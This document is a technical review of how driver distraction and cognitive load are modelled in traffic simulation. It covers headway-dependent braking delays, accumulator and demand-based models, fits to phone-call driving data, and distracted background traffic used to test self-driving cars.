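Experiments with a braking car ahead give very different answers about load. The average response times run from 0.55 to 3.5 seconds, and the delays that researchers attribute to load run from 50 milliseconds to 1.5 seconds. Engström's 2010 meta-analysis found that the time headway at the moment the lead car starts to brake accounts for most of this variation. Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, give the two fitted lines. With headway $h$ in seconds, the average response times in milliseconds are

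$$RT_{\text{no load}} = 445h + 286, \qquad RT_{\text{load}} = 882h - 112$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the delay that load adds:

$$\text{added delay} = 437h - 398$$

Below a headway of about 0.91 seconds, the added delay would be negative, which should not be taken literally, so a programmer could set it to zero there.

The table applies the formula to the two-car example, in which both cars travel at 25 metres per second and brake equally hard.

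| Headway | Response without load | Response with load | Added delay | Final gap without load | Final gap with load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 731 ms | 770 ms | 39 ms | 6.7 m | 5.8 m |
| 2 s | 1,176 ms | 1,652 ms | 476 ms | 20.6 m | 8.7 m |
| 3 s | 1,621 ms | 2,534 ms | 913 ms | 34.5 m | 11.7 m |

Suppose a programmer relies on a study done at a two-second headway and adds 476 milliseconds to the response time of every driver on the phone. At a one-second headway, the total response time becomes 1.2 seconds and the cars collide while closing at about 26 km/h. According to the formula, the average driver would have stopped nearly six metres short. At a three-second headway, the added delay is too short, at about half of what the formula gives.

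The evidence for the formula is limited, however. Engström's analysis covered six studies, but one reported only the delay, so the two lines are based on ten comparisons of response times from the other five. Several papers described their scenarios incompletely, so Engström had to estimate the headways. One study measured when drivers released the accelerator instead of when they braked. Only two studies involved phone conversations. In the others, participants took memory tests, silently rehearsed digits or operated an email system by voice.

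The studies differed in more than headway. Two of them compared younger and older drivers, and the older drivers kept longer gaps and responded later. Some of the apparent effect of headway could therefore come from age, the difficulty of the mental task, or how sharply the lead car braked. An experiment that varied both headway and load would be much more convincing than a line fitted to ten averages.

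The line for drivers without load passes one informal check. Ratcliff and Strayer had modelled braking as a response to the lead car's brake lights, without including headway, and reported average response times of 798 and 1,060 milliseconds in two experiments without explaining the difference. Engström and colleagues estimated the headways at 1.3 and 2.0 seconds, for which the line predicts 864 and 1,176 milliseconds. Their lower estimate seems to contain an error, because the following distance they used, about 100 feet at 60 miles per hour, gives a headway of 1.14 seconds. With that correction, the first prediction falls to 792 milliseconds, close to the reported 798.

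### Adding up the evidence to brake

To explain the pattern, Engström and colleagues built an accumulator model, in which evidence adds up over time until it reaches a threshold and the driver brakes:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = w_L L(t) + w_b b + c + \varepsilon(t)$$

$A$ is the accumulated evidence, which starts at 0, cannot go negative and triggers braking at 1. $L$ is looming, the rate at which the lead car's image widens, in radians per second. The brake-light signal $b$ switches to 1 when the lead car starts to brake. The term $c$ is the contribution from cognitive control, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The weights $w_L$ and $w_b$ set how strongly the driver responds to looming and to the brake lights.

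Load changes only $c$, which is 0.41 for a driver with nothing else to think about and 0 for a loaded driver. The other fitted values are the same for both: $w_L = 174$, $w_b = -0.1$ and a noise level of 0.3.

Adding up the rate at which an image grows gives its total growth, so without noise a loaded driver brakes once the lead car looks about 0.4 degrees wider than it did at the start. A more distant car's image takes longer to grow by that much, so the delay increases with headway. For an unloaded driver, the model also adds a constant 0.41 − 0.1 = 0.31 per second, which alone would reach the threshold after about 3.2 seconds.

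In the researchers' simulations, both cars start at 85 km/h and the lead car brakes at half the acceleration of gravity. Leaving out the noise, the fitted equation gives these added delays:

| Headway | Accumulator model | Regression formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.12 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 s | 0.43 s | 0.48 s |
| 3 s | 0.83 s | 0.91 s |

Switching off one constant is enough to produce most of the pattern, which is impressive for such a simple model. However, the regression lines describe the averages at least as well. Engström and colleagues acknowledge this and present the model as an explanation, not as a better way to predict response times.

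The negative brake-light weight does not fit that explanation well. In their account, an unloaded driver uses cognitive control to strengthen a weak signal from the brake lights. In the fitted equation, the brake lights slightly discourage braking, and of the two, only the control term promotes it. The fit may be unable to separate them well because both begin at the same moment. Other evidence on brake lights is mixed. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that use accumulator models in traffic. In one, by Durrani and Lee, brake lights made no measurable contribution to response times, while in another, by Xue and colleagues, they did affect the fit.

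The fitting was also rough. The researchers treated each study's average response time as one driver's response, and gave every simulated lead car the same speed and braking, although these differed between the original experiments. The model predicts that response times vary more at longer headways, which would be useful for simulating the occasional driver who responds very late. However, the original papers did not report enough about variability to test this. The model also treats load as either present or absent, so an easy chat and a furious argument both set $c$ to zero.

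Load could also weaken the response to the evidence itself. That was the best explanation of load in a 2026 study by Ma and colleagues, which modelled pedestrians deciding when to cross a road and is covered in the review by Bontje and colleagues. Recordings of brain activity supported it. In the braking model, this would mean lowering $w_L$ and keeping $c$ the same. Cutting $w_L$ by 30% adds 0.11 seconds at a one-second headway and 0.18 seconds at three, so the added delay grows far too little with headway to match the meta-analysis. Crossing a road is a more deliberate decision than emergency braking, so each account could be right for its own task.

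Accumulators are also not always the best choice. Xue and colleagues found that theirs fitted brake response times better than models in which the driver brakes at a fixed level of looming, but a statistical regression fitted them better still. The review is not entirely independent, since 23 of the 28 publications share an author with it.

### When the braking comes as a surprise

In most of these experiments, the lead car braked repeatedly, and in some the researchers told participants to brake as soon as they saw it slow down. An unloaded driver could therefore stay ready for the next brake light. On a real road, hardly anyone is waiting for the car ahead to make an emergency stop. If neither the loaded nor the unloaded driver is ready, $c$ is zero for both and the model predicts that load adds no delay.

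Engström and colleagues therefore expect load to have a smaller effect on real roads than in experiments. For a simulated emergency, 437$h$ − 398 may be closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. The surprise braking in Nilsson's simulator is consistent with this but does not confirm it, because the overtaking car was close when it braked and the headway formula would also predict little delay. A surprise stop at a three-second headway would be a much better test, since the formula predicts a delay of 0.9 seconds and the model without a control term predicts none.

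By contrast, the earlier *Effects of working memory load and repeated scenario exposure* (Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström, 2010) reports a delay that had no detectable dependence on how often drivers had already met the same critical braking event. A memory task delayed their release of the accelerator by 178 milliseconds. Repeating the event made them release it much sooner, as one would expect once the event no longer surprised them. Load had no effect on the time to move the foot from the accelerator to the brake.

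If load only interfered with readiness, the delay should have been smallest at the first braking event. The researchers concluded in 2010 that results from repeated braking events may well apply to unexpected ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Engström argued later. The study may have missed a real difference, but programmers should still allow for a possible small delay of this size, even for surprise events.

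### The case that talking slows drivers

David Strayer's research group has produced much of the evidence that phone conversations are dangerous. The meta-analysis includes two of the group's simulator studies, which are the only two in it with real conversations. Participants followed a car that braked from time to time while they talked on the phone about topics they had picked from a list. They braked later than when they were not talking. Chan describes another experiment, in which Strayer and Drews recorded drivers' brain activity as the brake lights ahead came on. A signal associated with attention was weaker during a phone conversation, and drivers remembered fewer objects from the scene.

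Strayer and colleagues also measured the workload of mental tasks in real cars. In suburban driving, drivers doing a mental task looked left and right less often at critical places such as junctions. This finding doesn't depend on an artificial test or an instruction to brake quickly, and scanning matters on any road.

Most of the wider literature reports that conversation impairs performance. According to Monk and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Caird and colleagues found moderately slower responses to hazards and poorer detection of objects at the edge of the driver's view. *Analysis of the distraction impact on driving performance across driving styles*, a simulator paper from December 2025, cites an experiment in which young drivers on the phone took over 40% longer to respond to events at the side of the road. It also cites work that found faster responses during phone conversations,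 so the findings still conflict.

Going hands-free does not seem to remove the problem. *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior* (2025) cites experiments in which talking delayed responses with both handheld and hands-free phones. Caird and colleagues found that talking to a passenger had comparable effects on response time, detection and lane-keeping, although one might expect a passenger to stop talking when the traffic gets difficult.

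The cognitive control hypothesis is consistent with much of this. Looking both ways at a junction and noticing something at the side of the road probably take more deliberate effort than braking for a car straight ahead. Nilsson's null result for emergency braking therefore does not show that conversation is harmless.

### Does talking cause crashes?

Conversation appears much less harmful in naturalistic studies. *Effects of cognitive tasks on car drivers' behaviors and physiological responses* (Nilsson, 2022) reports that these studies typically find no increase in crashes or near-crashes during phone conversations, and that several found a decrease. One of these, by Victor and colleagues, found a lower risk of rear-end collisions. Monk and colleagues cite similar results for conversations with passengers.

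By contrast, the 2025 paper on talking and gaze cites a fourfold increase in crash risk for drivers using a mobile phone, with comparable risks for hand-held and hands-free use. Part of the discrepancy may come from what counts as phone use. In-car video can separate talking from reaching and dialling, which increase the risk several times, but it cannot show how absorbed the driver is. Crashes are also rare, so researchers have to group different types and often add near-crashes, and the total could hide a modest increase in one type of crash.

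Nilsson and Monk and colleagues discuss several reasons why slower responses in experiments might not lead to more crashes. A popular explanation is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving a longer gap or pausing the conversation. Judging by the headway formula, a longer gap would not be enough by itself. In the two-car example, an unloaded driver with a 1.5-second headway stops with about 14 metres to spare. A loaded driver would need a headway of about 3.7 seconds for the same margin, and few people leave that much room in traffic. Either drivers also compensate in other ways or, as seems more likely, the formula overstates the delay in real emergencies.

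Talking may also replace something worse, since a driver on a hands-free call is probably not texting and a conversation can keep a tired driver awake. Talking would then look safe compared with ordinary driving, which includes texting and drowsiness. A talking driver could still be slower than an alert driver with nothing else to do, who is the baseline in most simulators.

Where drivers look may explain the rear-end result. Nilsson had 36 people drive past junctions and hidden exits in a simulator, with and without a memory task. With the task, they looked straight ahead more of the time and skipped some glances to the side, though the side glances they did make came at the usual moments. Looking ahead more should help a driver notice a braking car, but failing to check a side road could cause a different kind of crash.

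The experiments may exaggerate the effect. People behave differently when they know that someone is watching. A test of how fast they can brake also measures their best performance, which they rarely need on an ordinary trip, so a decline in it may change little in everyday driving. None of the studies tests these explanations against each other. Comparing crash types could help, given enough recordings, because the cognitive control hypothesis implies that talking should contribute more to crashes at complicated junctions than to rear-end crashes with strong looming.

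### Programming a driver who is talking

Neither an action queue nor HMIway-env's lapses suit a conversation, because both hold up emergency braking, which load seems to affect very little.

A more realistic simulation would leave the driver's response to strong looming, the rapid growth of the car ahead in the driver's view, almost unchanged, but make the driver less responsive to early cues. A driver who is talking might ignore brake lights and respond only when the car ahead looks visibly larger, or might benefit little from a warning sign. The driver could also skip some sideways glances at junctions, and keep accepting gaps in traffic on a wet road that would be safe on a dry one.

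To model braking with the accumulator, the programmer can set $c$ to zero while the driver is talking. The delay then follows from the gap and the lead car's braking, so nobody has to choose it. If the event is meant to be a surprise, $c$ should be zero for attentive drivers too. It would be sensible to run the simulation with and without an extra 178 milliseconds for the talking driver, because the experiments disagree about whether any delay remains.

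The road data then provide a rough check on the simulation. If simulated drivers have far more rear-end crashes while talking than during the rest of an ordinary trip, the simulation probably overstates how much conversation disrupts driving.

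## Calculating the delay from the demands of competing tasks

An accumulator makes the delay depend on the car ahead, but it treats a phone call as either present or absent. Van Lint and Calvert (2018), in *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation*, instead assign each task a level of mental demand. Driving takes up part of the driver's mental capacity, a phone call or a crash at the roadside adds to that demand, and the program calculates the delay from the total. The programmer therefore has to choose how demanding each task is instead of choosing the delay directly.

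### From demand to delay

The framework has two layers. The upper one is an ordinary car-following model that does not crash by itself, in this case a variant of the IDM. The lower one works out how overloaded the driver is and passes the upper layer late or distorted information. At each time step, it does the following:

1. It adds up the demands of all current tasks, each expressed as a fraction of an average driver's capacity, and divides the total by this driver's own capacity. The result is the saturation, $\rho$.
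2. It converts saturation into awareness, $A$. Awareness is 1 up to a saturation of 0.8, then falls in a straight line to 0.5 at a saturation of 2 and stays there.
3. It lengthens the response time and distorts the driver's view of the gap.

Between saturations of 0.8 and 2, the formulas are

$$A = 1 - 0.5\,\frac{\rho - 0.8}{1.2}, \qquad \tau = \tau_p + 2\,(1-A), \qquad s_{\text{perceived}} = \left[1 \pm (1-A)\right]s$$

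Here $\tau$ is the response time in seconds, $\tau_p$ is its value for a fully aware driver, and $s$ is the true gap. Some drivers always overestimate gaps and others always underestimate them, and the same error applies to the closing speed.

An overloaded driver may also compensate, an idea from the psychologist Ray Fuller, who argued that drivers try to keep the demands of driving within their capability. In the framework, the driver's desired speed falls in proportion to the saturation above 0.8. The desired headway should rise, according to the text, but the printed formula shortens it unless the coefficient is negative.

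### A driver passing a crash

Take the two cars travelling at 25 metres per second with a headway of 1.5 seconds, and suppose that they are passing a crash on the opposite carriageway. Van Lint and Calvert give staring at a crash a demand of 0.8. Car-following has a demand of 1 at very short headways, falling to 0.5 at three seconds or more. If "very short" means one second or less, the calculation for an average driver goes like this:

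- Following at 1.5 seconds has a demand of 0.875, so the total is 1.675.
- Awareness falls to 0.64.
- The driver responds 0.73 seconds later than a fully aware driver. If $\tau_p$ is 0.5 seconds, the response time is 1.23 seconds.
- The 37.5-metre gap looks like either 51 metres or 24 metres.

If the leader now brakes to a stop and the follower brakes equally hard, the follower stops with about 7 metres to spare, ignoring the misjudged gap. Without a crash to look at, the follower would have had 23 metres to spare.

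The delay changes as the car moves. Two hundred metres before the crash, the distraction has a demand of only 0.4 and the response time is 0.9 seconds. The delay also differs between drivers, because Van Lint and Calvert vary capacity from 0.8 to 1.2. At the crash site, response times range from 1.5 seconds for the least capable driver, which would use up the entire gap, to 1 second for the most capable. A fixed delay could not produce this variety, which the programmer gets by changing one number per driver.

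However, the delay changes with headway in a questionable way. The table compares the delay that the crash adds with the delay that mental load adds according to Engström's regression formula.

| Headway | Total demand | Delay added by the distraction | Delay added by mental load (Engström) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.8 | 0.67 s | 0.04 s |
| 1.5 s | 1.675 | 0.67 s | 0.26 s |
| 2 s | 1.55 | 0.63 s | 0.48 s |
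| 3 s | 1.3 | 0.42 s | 0.91 s |

In the framework, a distraction does the most harm when the car ahead is close, because following closely is itself demanding. Mental load, however, does the least harm at close range, probably because strong looming triggers braking almost automatically.

The two columns need not agree, because looking at a crash is a visual distraction and Engström's formula is for mental load. But van Lint and Calvert introduce their framework with the example of a phone call, and they add its demand to that of driving just as they do for looking at a crash. Even for visual distraction, Pekkanen's drivers went longer without looking when they had more room. Anyone simulating conversation should therefore be wary of the framework's delays at short headways.

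### One traffic jam, several explanations

Van Lint and Calvert used the crash scene to study rubbernecking, in which drivers slow down to look at an incident and cause a jam even though nothing is blocking their road. They simulated 15 minutes of traffic on a three-kilometre single-lane road, including a burst of traffic close to the road's capacity. They tried 72 combinations of misjudgement, delay, compensation and driver differences. Without distraction, the vehicles spent a combined 456 minutes on the road.

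When every driver underestimated gaps near the crash, the total time lost rose to 604 minutes. When they also underestimated closing speeds, it rose to 660 minutes and stop-and-go waves appeared. When half the drivers underestimated and half overestimated, the total was much lower, at 486 minutes.

Jams also formed when drivers judged everything correctly but deliberately slowed down and left more room. A traffic engineer could not tell from the jam alone whether drivers had misjudged the gap or chosen to be careful. The designer of a warning system needs to know which, because a warning might help a driver who has misjudged the gap but would only annoy one who has already dropped back.

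Misjudging the gap sometimes prevented a crash. In one run, a driver whose response time had risen to well over a second passed the scene safely because the gap looked shorter than it was. Two cars behind, a driver who overestimated the gap hit the car in front and started a chain of collisions. Time-to-collision values had shown little sign of danger beforehand.

Every run with a basic response time of one second produced collisions. This is weak evidence about real rubbernecking, because the simulated drivers could not anticipate the way real drivers do.

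Van Lint and Calvert call the shapes and values of their demand and awareness functions arbitrary. They also assume that overload makes people's misjudgements worse, and write of this assumption, "We have no empirical evidence to support this." The simulation shows that several explanations of rubbernecking are possible, but not which is right.

### Waiting for a turn to think

A cognitive architecture can simulate what the driver is doing at any given moment, which adding up demands leaves out. It is a general computer model of the mind that researchers use to simulate many tasks. The best known in driving research is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed. In ACT-R, the eyes, hands and memory can work at the same time, but a central process coordinates them by applying one rule at a time. Each rule takes about 50 milliseconds, and two tasks that both need the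 central process have to take turns using it.

Dario Salvucci built a driver in ACT-R that steers by looking at two points. The near point is the middle of the lane a short way in front of the car, and the far point may be the car ahead or the end of the visible road. If $\theta_n$ and $\theta_f$ are the directions of these points from the driver's viewpoint, the change in steering angle is

$$\Delta\varphi = k_f\,\Delta\theta_f + k_n\,\Delta\theta_n + k_I\,\theta_n\,\Delta t$$

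Each $k$ is a constant, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the last update. The first two terms keep the points steady in the driver's view, and the last term brings the car back to the middle of the lane.

Without a phone, the driver finds the near point, finds the far point, adjusts the wheel and starts again, all within a fraction of a second. Suppose the driver is dialling a number and has just adjusted the wheel. Before the next steering update, the driver recalls a digit, looks down at the keypad, finds the key and presses it, and only then looks back at the near point.

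If the steps needed to press a key delay the next steering update by one second, a car travelling at 25 metres per second and pointing half a degree away from the direction of the lane drifts about 22 centimetres in that time. With an update every 0.2 seconds, it would drift only about 4 centimetres between updates. After the longer delay, both points used for steering have moved further in the driver's view, so the formula produces a larger correction. The one-second delay results from the steps needed to press the key and is not programmed directly.

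Calculating the delay this way lets researchers predict how a phone will affect driving before anyone drives with it. In 2002, Salvucci and Kristen Macuga published predictions for four ways of dialling. The model predicted that the methods requiring a lot of looking would disrupt driving most, even if other methods took longer. An experiment in a driving simulator confirmed several of the predictions. A single demand value would show this difference between a long task and a visually demanding one only if the programmer already knew about it.

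Conversation is harder to explain this way. *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping* (Markkula and Engström, 2017) lists about twenty studies in which drivers kept a steadier position in the lane under purely mental load. If talking also took turns with steering, we would expect drivers to steer later and wander more.

Mental effort may raise general alertness and make the brain more responsive to small steering errors. In an accumulator model of this effect, steering error is the evidence. When the evidence built up faster, the model made earlier, smaller corrections and drove more steadily, as drivers did in the studies of mental load. Slower accumulation reproduced the wandering and large corrections of drowsy drivers.

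Van Lint and Calvert's framework could include a distraction that improves driving, but it could not predict one, because the programmer decides in advance whether a task helps or harms. When simulating a driver who is talking, leaving steering performance unchanged would be a safer modelling choice than worsening it along with every other part of driving.

### Fitting task difficulty to phone calls

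Saifuzzaman, Zheng and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting the Task–Capability Interface model for incorporating human factors into car-following models*, also start from Fuller's theory, but put a measure of difficulty directly into existing car-following models, including the IDM:

$$\text{difficulty} = \left(\frac{v\,T}{(1-\delta)\,s}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $v$ is speed, $s$ is spacing and $T$ is the driver's preferred headway. With $\delta = 0$, difficulty is 1 at the preferred headway and rises as the gap shrinks, so the driver holds back. A positive $\delta$ makes the driver more cautious, and a negative one makes the driver more aggressive. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how sharply difficulty changes.

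The model calculates how the driver compensates, but not the delay. A phone call adds a fixed amount, estimated from recordings, to the response time. Dutruel (2025), in *A Systematic Implementation and Validation of Distractions in TCI Traffic Models*, a master's thesis from Delft, notes that the fit could have improved if this amount were allowed to be negative, so that a call would speed up responses. The thesis ruled this out because it assumed that distraction can only make driving worse.

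The recordings came from a driving simulator in Queensland, where 32 people aged 18 to 26 drove with and without a phone call. Saifuzzaman and colleagues reported that their version of the IDM performed better than the original. In one comparison without a phone, the spacing error was 19.1% for their version and 24.4% for the original. Dutruel used the same recordings and got the opposite result, with errors of 16.8% for the new model and 10.3% for the original IDM. Repeating the earlier study's two-stage fitting procedure reduced the new model's error only to 16.5%.

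The plain IDM did far better in Dutruel's Delft study than in the original paper, which explains most of the disagreement between their results. Dutruel used different software and did not rerun the original, so the cause of the difference is unknown. Until someone finds it, the reported advantage is weak evidence that including task difficulty improves a car-following model.

### Does calculating demand improve the fit?

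Dutruel mainly wanted to build one model that could handle different distractions. The model extends van Lint and Calvert's framework by specifying when a distraction starts, how strong it is and what it affects. Dutruel fitted this model and three others to the handheld calls from Queensland and to recordings from a simulator in Naples, where 32 people drove on a motorway while doing an optional mental puzzle on a screen. The table shows how closely the simulated headways match the real ones, with 100% being a perfect match.

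| Model | Puzzle, fitted to each driver | Phone call, fitted to each driver | Phone call, tested on new drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IDM | 86.7% | 92.7% | 80–82% |
| Saifuzzaman and colleagues | 86.0% | 91.8% | 70–80% |
| Van Lint and Calvert | 85.8% | 92.7% | 79–84% |
| Dutruel | 86.8% | 94.1% | 77–81% |

The new model matched headways during phone calls significantly better when Dutruel fitted it to each driver. The advantage disappeared when Dutruel used average settings from one group of drivers to predict another group's headways, which suggests that the extra settings had mostly captured quirks of individual drivers. The plain IDM, which doesn't account for phone use, did about as well as any other model.

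Dutruel concludes that the models perform equally well on the puzzle data, but this may overrate the complicated ones. The significance test assumes the scores came from separate groups of drivers, but every model was scored on the same drivers. For nearly every driver, the plain IDM scored 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than either of the two older distraction models. A test that compared the models driver by driver might well have found this small lead significant.

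The Naples data were also a poor test of the framework. Drivers typically left gaps of four or five seconds, long enough that the demand of car-following never rose above its minimum in the drive Dutruel examines most closely. That drive therefore did not test the part of the model that links demand to headway.

Another problem is that distraction shortens the desired headway in Dutruel's model, so at low speeds a distracted driver accelerates towards the car in front. Dutruel appears to have taken this from van Lint and Calvert's printed formula. Fuller's theory predicts that drivers compensate in the opposite way, and the Naples drivers seem to have done so, since their fitted headways were longer with the puzzle than without it.

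*Incorporating human factors into LCM using fuzzy TCI model* presents a version of the framework that uses fuzzy logic. It replaces exact values with overlapping categories because people's own sense of difficulty is vague. This version has not settled the matter either. Its validation used only five recorded drives, and Dutruel calculates a p-value of 0.85 for the improvement, so the results provide no evidence of an improvement.

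### How demanding is a phone call?

Dutruel's fits give values for the demand of a phone call, but these depend on the model, so they can't count as measurements of how demanding the call was. For the same calls, the average demand was about 0.34 in van Lint and Calvert's version and 0.52 in Dutruel's. In the two-car example, the call would add about 0.28 seconds to the driver's response time with the first value and 0.43 seconds with the second.

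Other settings can compensate for one another in the same way. Dutruel tested the fitting procedure on artificial drives with known settings. In one drive, the simulated driver had a standstill gap of 8 metres and a preferred headway of 1.2 seconds. The procedure estimated 1.7 metres and 1.48 seconds, yet reproduced the headways almost perfectly. It did recover the response time and, in the drives that included a distraction, the distraction's demand. But those drives came from the same model that Dutruel was fitting, and real drivers do not follow that model.

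With the real phone calls, van Lint and Calvert's version gave drivers a desired speed of about 120 km/h (34 m/s), while the car they followed never exceeded 35 km/h. Overload then cut the desired speed by roughly half. A lower desired speed and a less demanding call might have fitted the data nearly as well.

One solution would be to measure demand separately from driving. The Naples experiment estimated mental effort from heart rate, pupil size, eyelid opening and brain activity. Average effort was the same with and without the puzzle, possibly because drivers had made driving easier by leaving more room. But effort did not rise noticeably when they looked at a question either. Dutruel suggests that effort may be a poor guide to demand, or that drivers could too easily ignore an optional puzzle. A compulsory task of known difficulty would help distinguish between these explanations.

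Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026), in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?*, think the usual way of comparing models is flawed, because two models can have similar average errors while each does well on different drivers. They therefore compare models drive by drive, counting how often each is best and subtracting how often it is worst. They applied this method to 800 versions of the IDM with different combinations of delays, misjudgements, anticipation and compensation. Their revision of the basic IDM beat the original and the other revisions they tested on three sets of real traffic recordings.

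They also warn that each added mechanism brings more uncertain settings, which can cancel out any gain in realism. They found that, beyond some point, fitting ordinary driving better means fitting dangerous situations worse, and vice versa. Dutruel's recordings show mostly ordinary following, so a demand value that fits them well could still give the wrong delay when the car in front makes an emergency stop.

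## Distracted drivers in the traffic around a self-driving car

Suppose a self-driving car brakes for a queue and the driver behind, who is reading a text, runs into it. In a test, that crash may count against the self-driving car even though it did nothing wrong. Researchers therefore need background drivers with realistic lapses and a way to work out which crashes the self-driving car could have avoided.

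### Simple settings in traffic simulators

In CARLA, a module called the Traffic Manager drives the background cars. CARLA's *Parameters.cpp* gives each car four percentages, all zero by default, for running traffic lights, running traffic signs, ignoring other vehicles and ignoring pedestrians. The example in CARLA's *Traffic manager* tutorial gives each car a random chance, between 0 and 50%, of ignoring traffic lights.

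A percentage of this kind doesn't specify how long a lapse lasts. A real driver who looks up from a phone and sees a red light brakes late, whereas the simulated one either responds normally or doesn't respond. The effect also depends on how often the program draws at random. If a car has a 10% chance of ignoring vehicles and the program draws once per encounter, the car fails to brake in one encounter in ten. If the program draws 20 times a second, the car notices the vehicle ahead within a tenth of a second 99% of the time.

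A programmer can simulate a glance at a phone more closely by setting a driver's chance of ignoring other vehicles to 100% and returning it to zero two seconds later. CARLA also has a setting that makes one car ignore another specific car, so a background driver could overlook the car under test while still responding to everyone else.

In SUMO, a driver with low awareness keeps responding, but to slightly wrong information. SUMO adds an error $\epsilon$, which drifts randomly around zero, to the gap $s$ and the speed difference $\Delta v$:

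$$s_{\text{perceived}} = s + 0.75\,s\,\epsilon, \qquad \Delta v_{\text{perceived}} = \Delta v + 0.15\,s\,\epsilon$$

At an awareness of 0.5, the default noise level is 0.1 and the error's time scale is 50 seconds. If 0.1 is the typical size of $\epsilon$, the driver misjudges a 37.5-metre gap by about 2.8 metres and the speed difference by about 0.6 metres per second. These errors tend to stay in the same direction for most of a minute. The two errors reinforce each other, because a driver who overestimates the gap also overestimates the speed of the car ahead.

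A constant level of awareness might suit a tired driver, but someone texting sees the road accurately one moment and not at all the next. To simulate these lapses, the programmer has to lower and raise the awareness level during the run. About half the time, the error in the simulated driver's perception also makes the driver too cautious.

In the commercial simulator Vissim, a user can separately make a driver temporarily stop reacting to vehicles ahead, move sideways in the lane, or misjudge other vehicles' speeds, according to PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter driver error*. The sideways movement matters to a self-driving car in the next lane, and neither CARLA's four percentages nor SUMO's awareness setting produces it.

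### How HDSim distracts a background car

HDSim uses a language model to decide what a distracted driver fails to see. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests*. Each background car has its own self-driving model, called Roach, which chooses actions from a bird's-eye image of the surroundings. HDSim leaves Roach unchanged and alters the image, in four steps:

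1. The researcher chooses a style with three parts: personality, physical state and attention. A purely distracted driver is "normal, normal, distracted".
2. The language model writes a short description of such a driver, then turns it into instructions for distorting what the driver sees. For an aggressive driver, one instruction is to make the cars ahead look further away than they are.
3. The language model turns the instructions into code. It can use 16 ready-made functions, which do things like move an object, resize it or change a traffic light, and it has 62 handwritten scripts as examples.
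4. At every simulation step, the code alters the image, and Roach picks an action as if the altered image were true.

To simulate a distracted driver, HDSim's code might show the car ahead where it was a second ago. The background car would then fail to brake because it lacked up-to-date information, like a person looking at a phone. After a crash, a researcher can compare the true image with the altered one to see what the driver missed. However, the distortion is based on the language model's general knowledge and the example scripts rather than on recordings of distracted people. Classifiers also recognised HDSim's distracted driving far less reliably than its aggressive driving.

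Personality stays fixed during a run and physical state changes every 2,000 steps. Changes in attention arrive through a Poisson process, which means at random moments but at a constant average rate. Li and colleagues give the rate as 0.064 without a unit, and the version they published at a 2026 conference, *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests*, doesn't give one either. The choice matters a great deal:

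| If the rate is per | Average time between changes |
|---|---|
| Simulation step, at 20 steps a second | 0.8 s |
| Second | 15.6 s |
| Minute | 15.6 min |

Li and colleagues report that HDSim calls the language model only three to six times per route. In the published algorithm, every change in attention needs a call, so the low number of calls seems to rule out a per-step rate of attention changes. The first two calls set up the driver, so a rate per second would fit only if routes lasted about a minute or less. A rate per minute would make changes so rare that most drivers would never have one.

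A more basic problem is that nothing in the algorithm switches distraction off. It creates the instructions for distraction at the first step and applies them at every later step, unless a random change replaces them with new ones. Unless the generated code contains its own time limits, an HDSim driver is distracted for the whole route, and 0.064 is only the rate at which the type of distraction changes.

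### What happened to the cars under test

Li and colleagues tested InterFuser, a self-driving system that combines data from several sensors, in one of CARLA's towns with 30 background cars. InterFuser drove ten routes three times each. Among normal drivers, it had a perfect driving score of 100. The table shows how far the score fell when all 30 drivers had the same driving style.

| Style of all 30 background drivers | Fall in driving score |
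|---|---|
| Cautious | 21.9% |
| Distracted | 35.4% |
| Fatigued | 38.1% |
| Drunk | 52.3% |
| Aggressive | 54.5% |
| Drunk and distracted | 31.3% |
| Aggressive and distracted | 62.7% |

Drivers who were both drunk and distracted did less harm than drivers who were only drunk. The researchers attribute such results to interactions between styles, which is possible, but they report no margins of error, and with 30 runs per style the results could easily be due to chance. For the same reason, the small difference between distraction and fatigue is not good evidence that one does more harm than the other.

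The driving score also reflects crashes only indirectly. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and each collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5. If collisions with vehicles were the only infractions and occurred at random, an average of $m$ per route would multiply the average score by $e^{-0.4m}$. InterFuser still completed its routes among distracted drivers, so the 35.4% fall in its score would mean about 1.1 collisions per route, compared with 2.0 among aggressive drivers.

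Li and colleagues' headline claim is that HDSim reveals up to 68% more failures. The largest drop they report is 67.6%, in the driving score of another system, AIM, in traffic with aggressive drivers. The 68% therefore seems to be a drop in score, not a rise in the number of failures.

### A weak car or hostile traffic?

More than one collision per route suggests a serious problem, but the problem could be in the simulated traffic rather than the system under test. Li and colleagues argue that HDSim exposes weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. One of their cases supports this, because the system failed to brake in time for a conflict that arose when a distracted driver missed early cues. Self-driving cars will meet drivers who make mistakes, and should brake for them when they can.

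In another case, the system under test braked abruptly, and a fatigued driver responded late and ran into it. The researchers count this as a failure of the system as well. They matched these cases, and one with an aggressive driver, to real crashes in US government records. The matches show that such crashes happen, but not how often.

HDSim's results suggest the traffic was unusually dangerous. To check that the background drivers were competent, Li and colleagues sent each driving style through normal traffic. The normal driver scored 91.2 and the distracted one scored 7 points lower. If the whole difference came from collisions with vehicles, the distracted driver had about one extra collision every five routes, far more than any real phone user has. Drivers also lose points for running red lights, so the true collision rate is probably lower.

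Thirty drivers are also very unlikely to all be distracted at once. In the naturalistic study of time spent on phones, drivers interacted with a phone for 11.7% of their driving time. If 30 drivers did so independently, three or four would typically be using a phone at any given moment, and the probability that all 30 were would be about $10^{-28}$.

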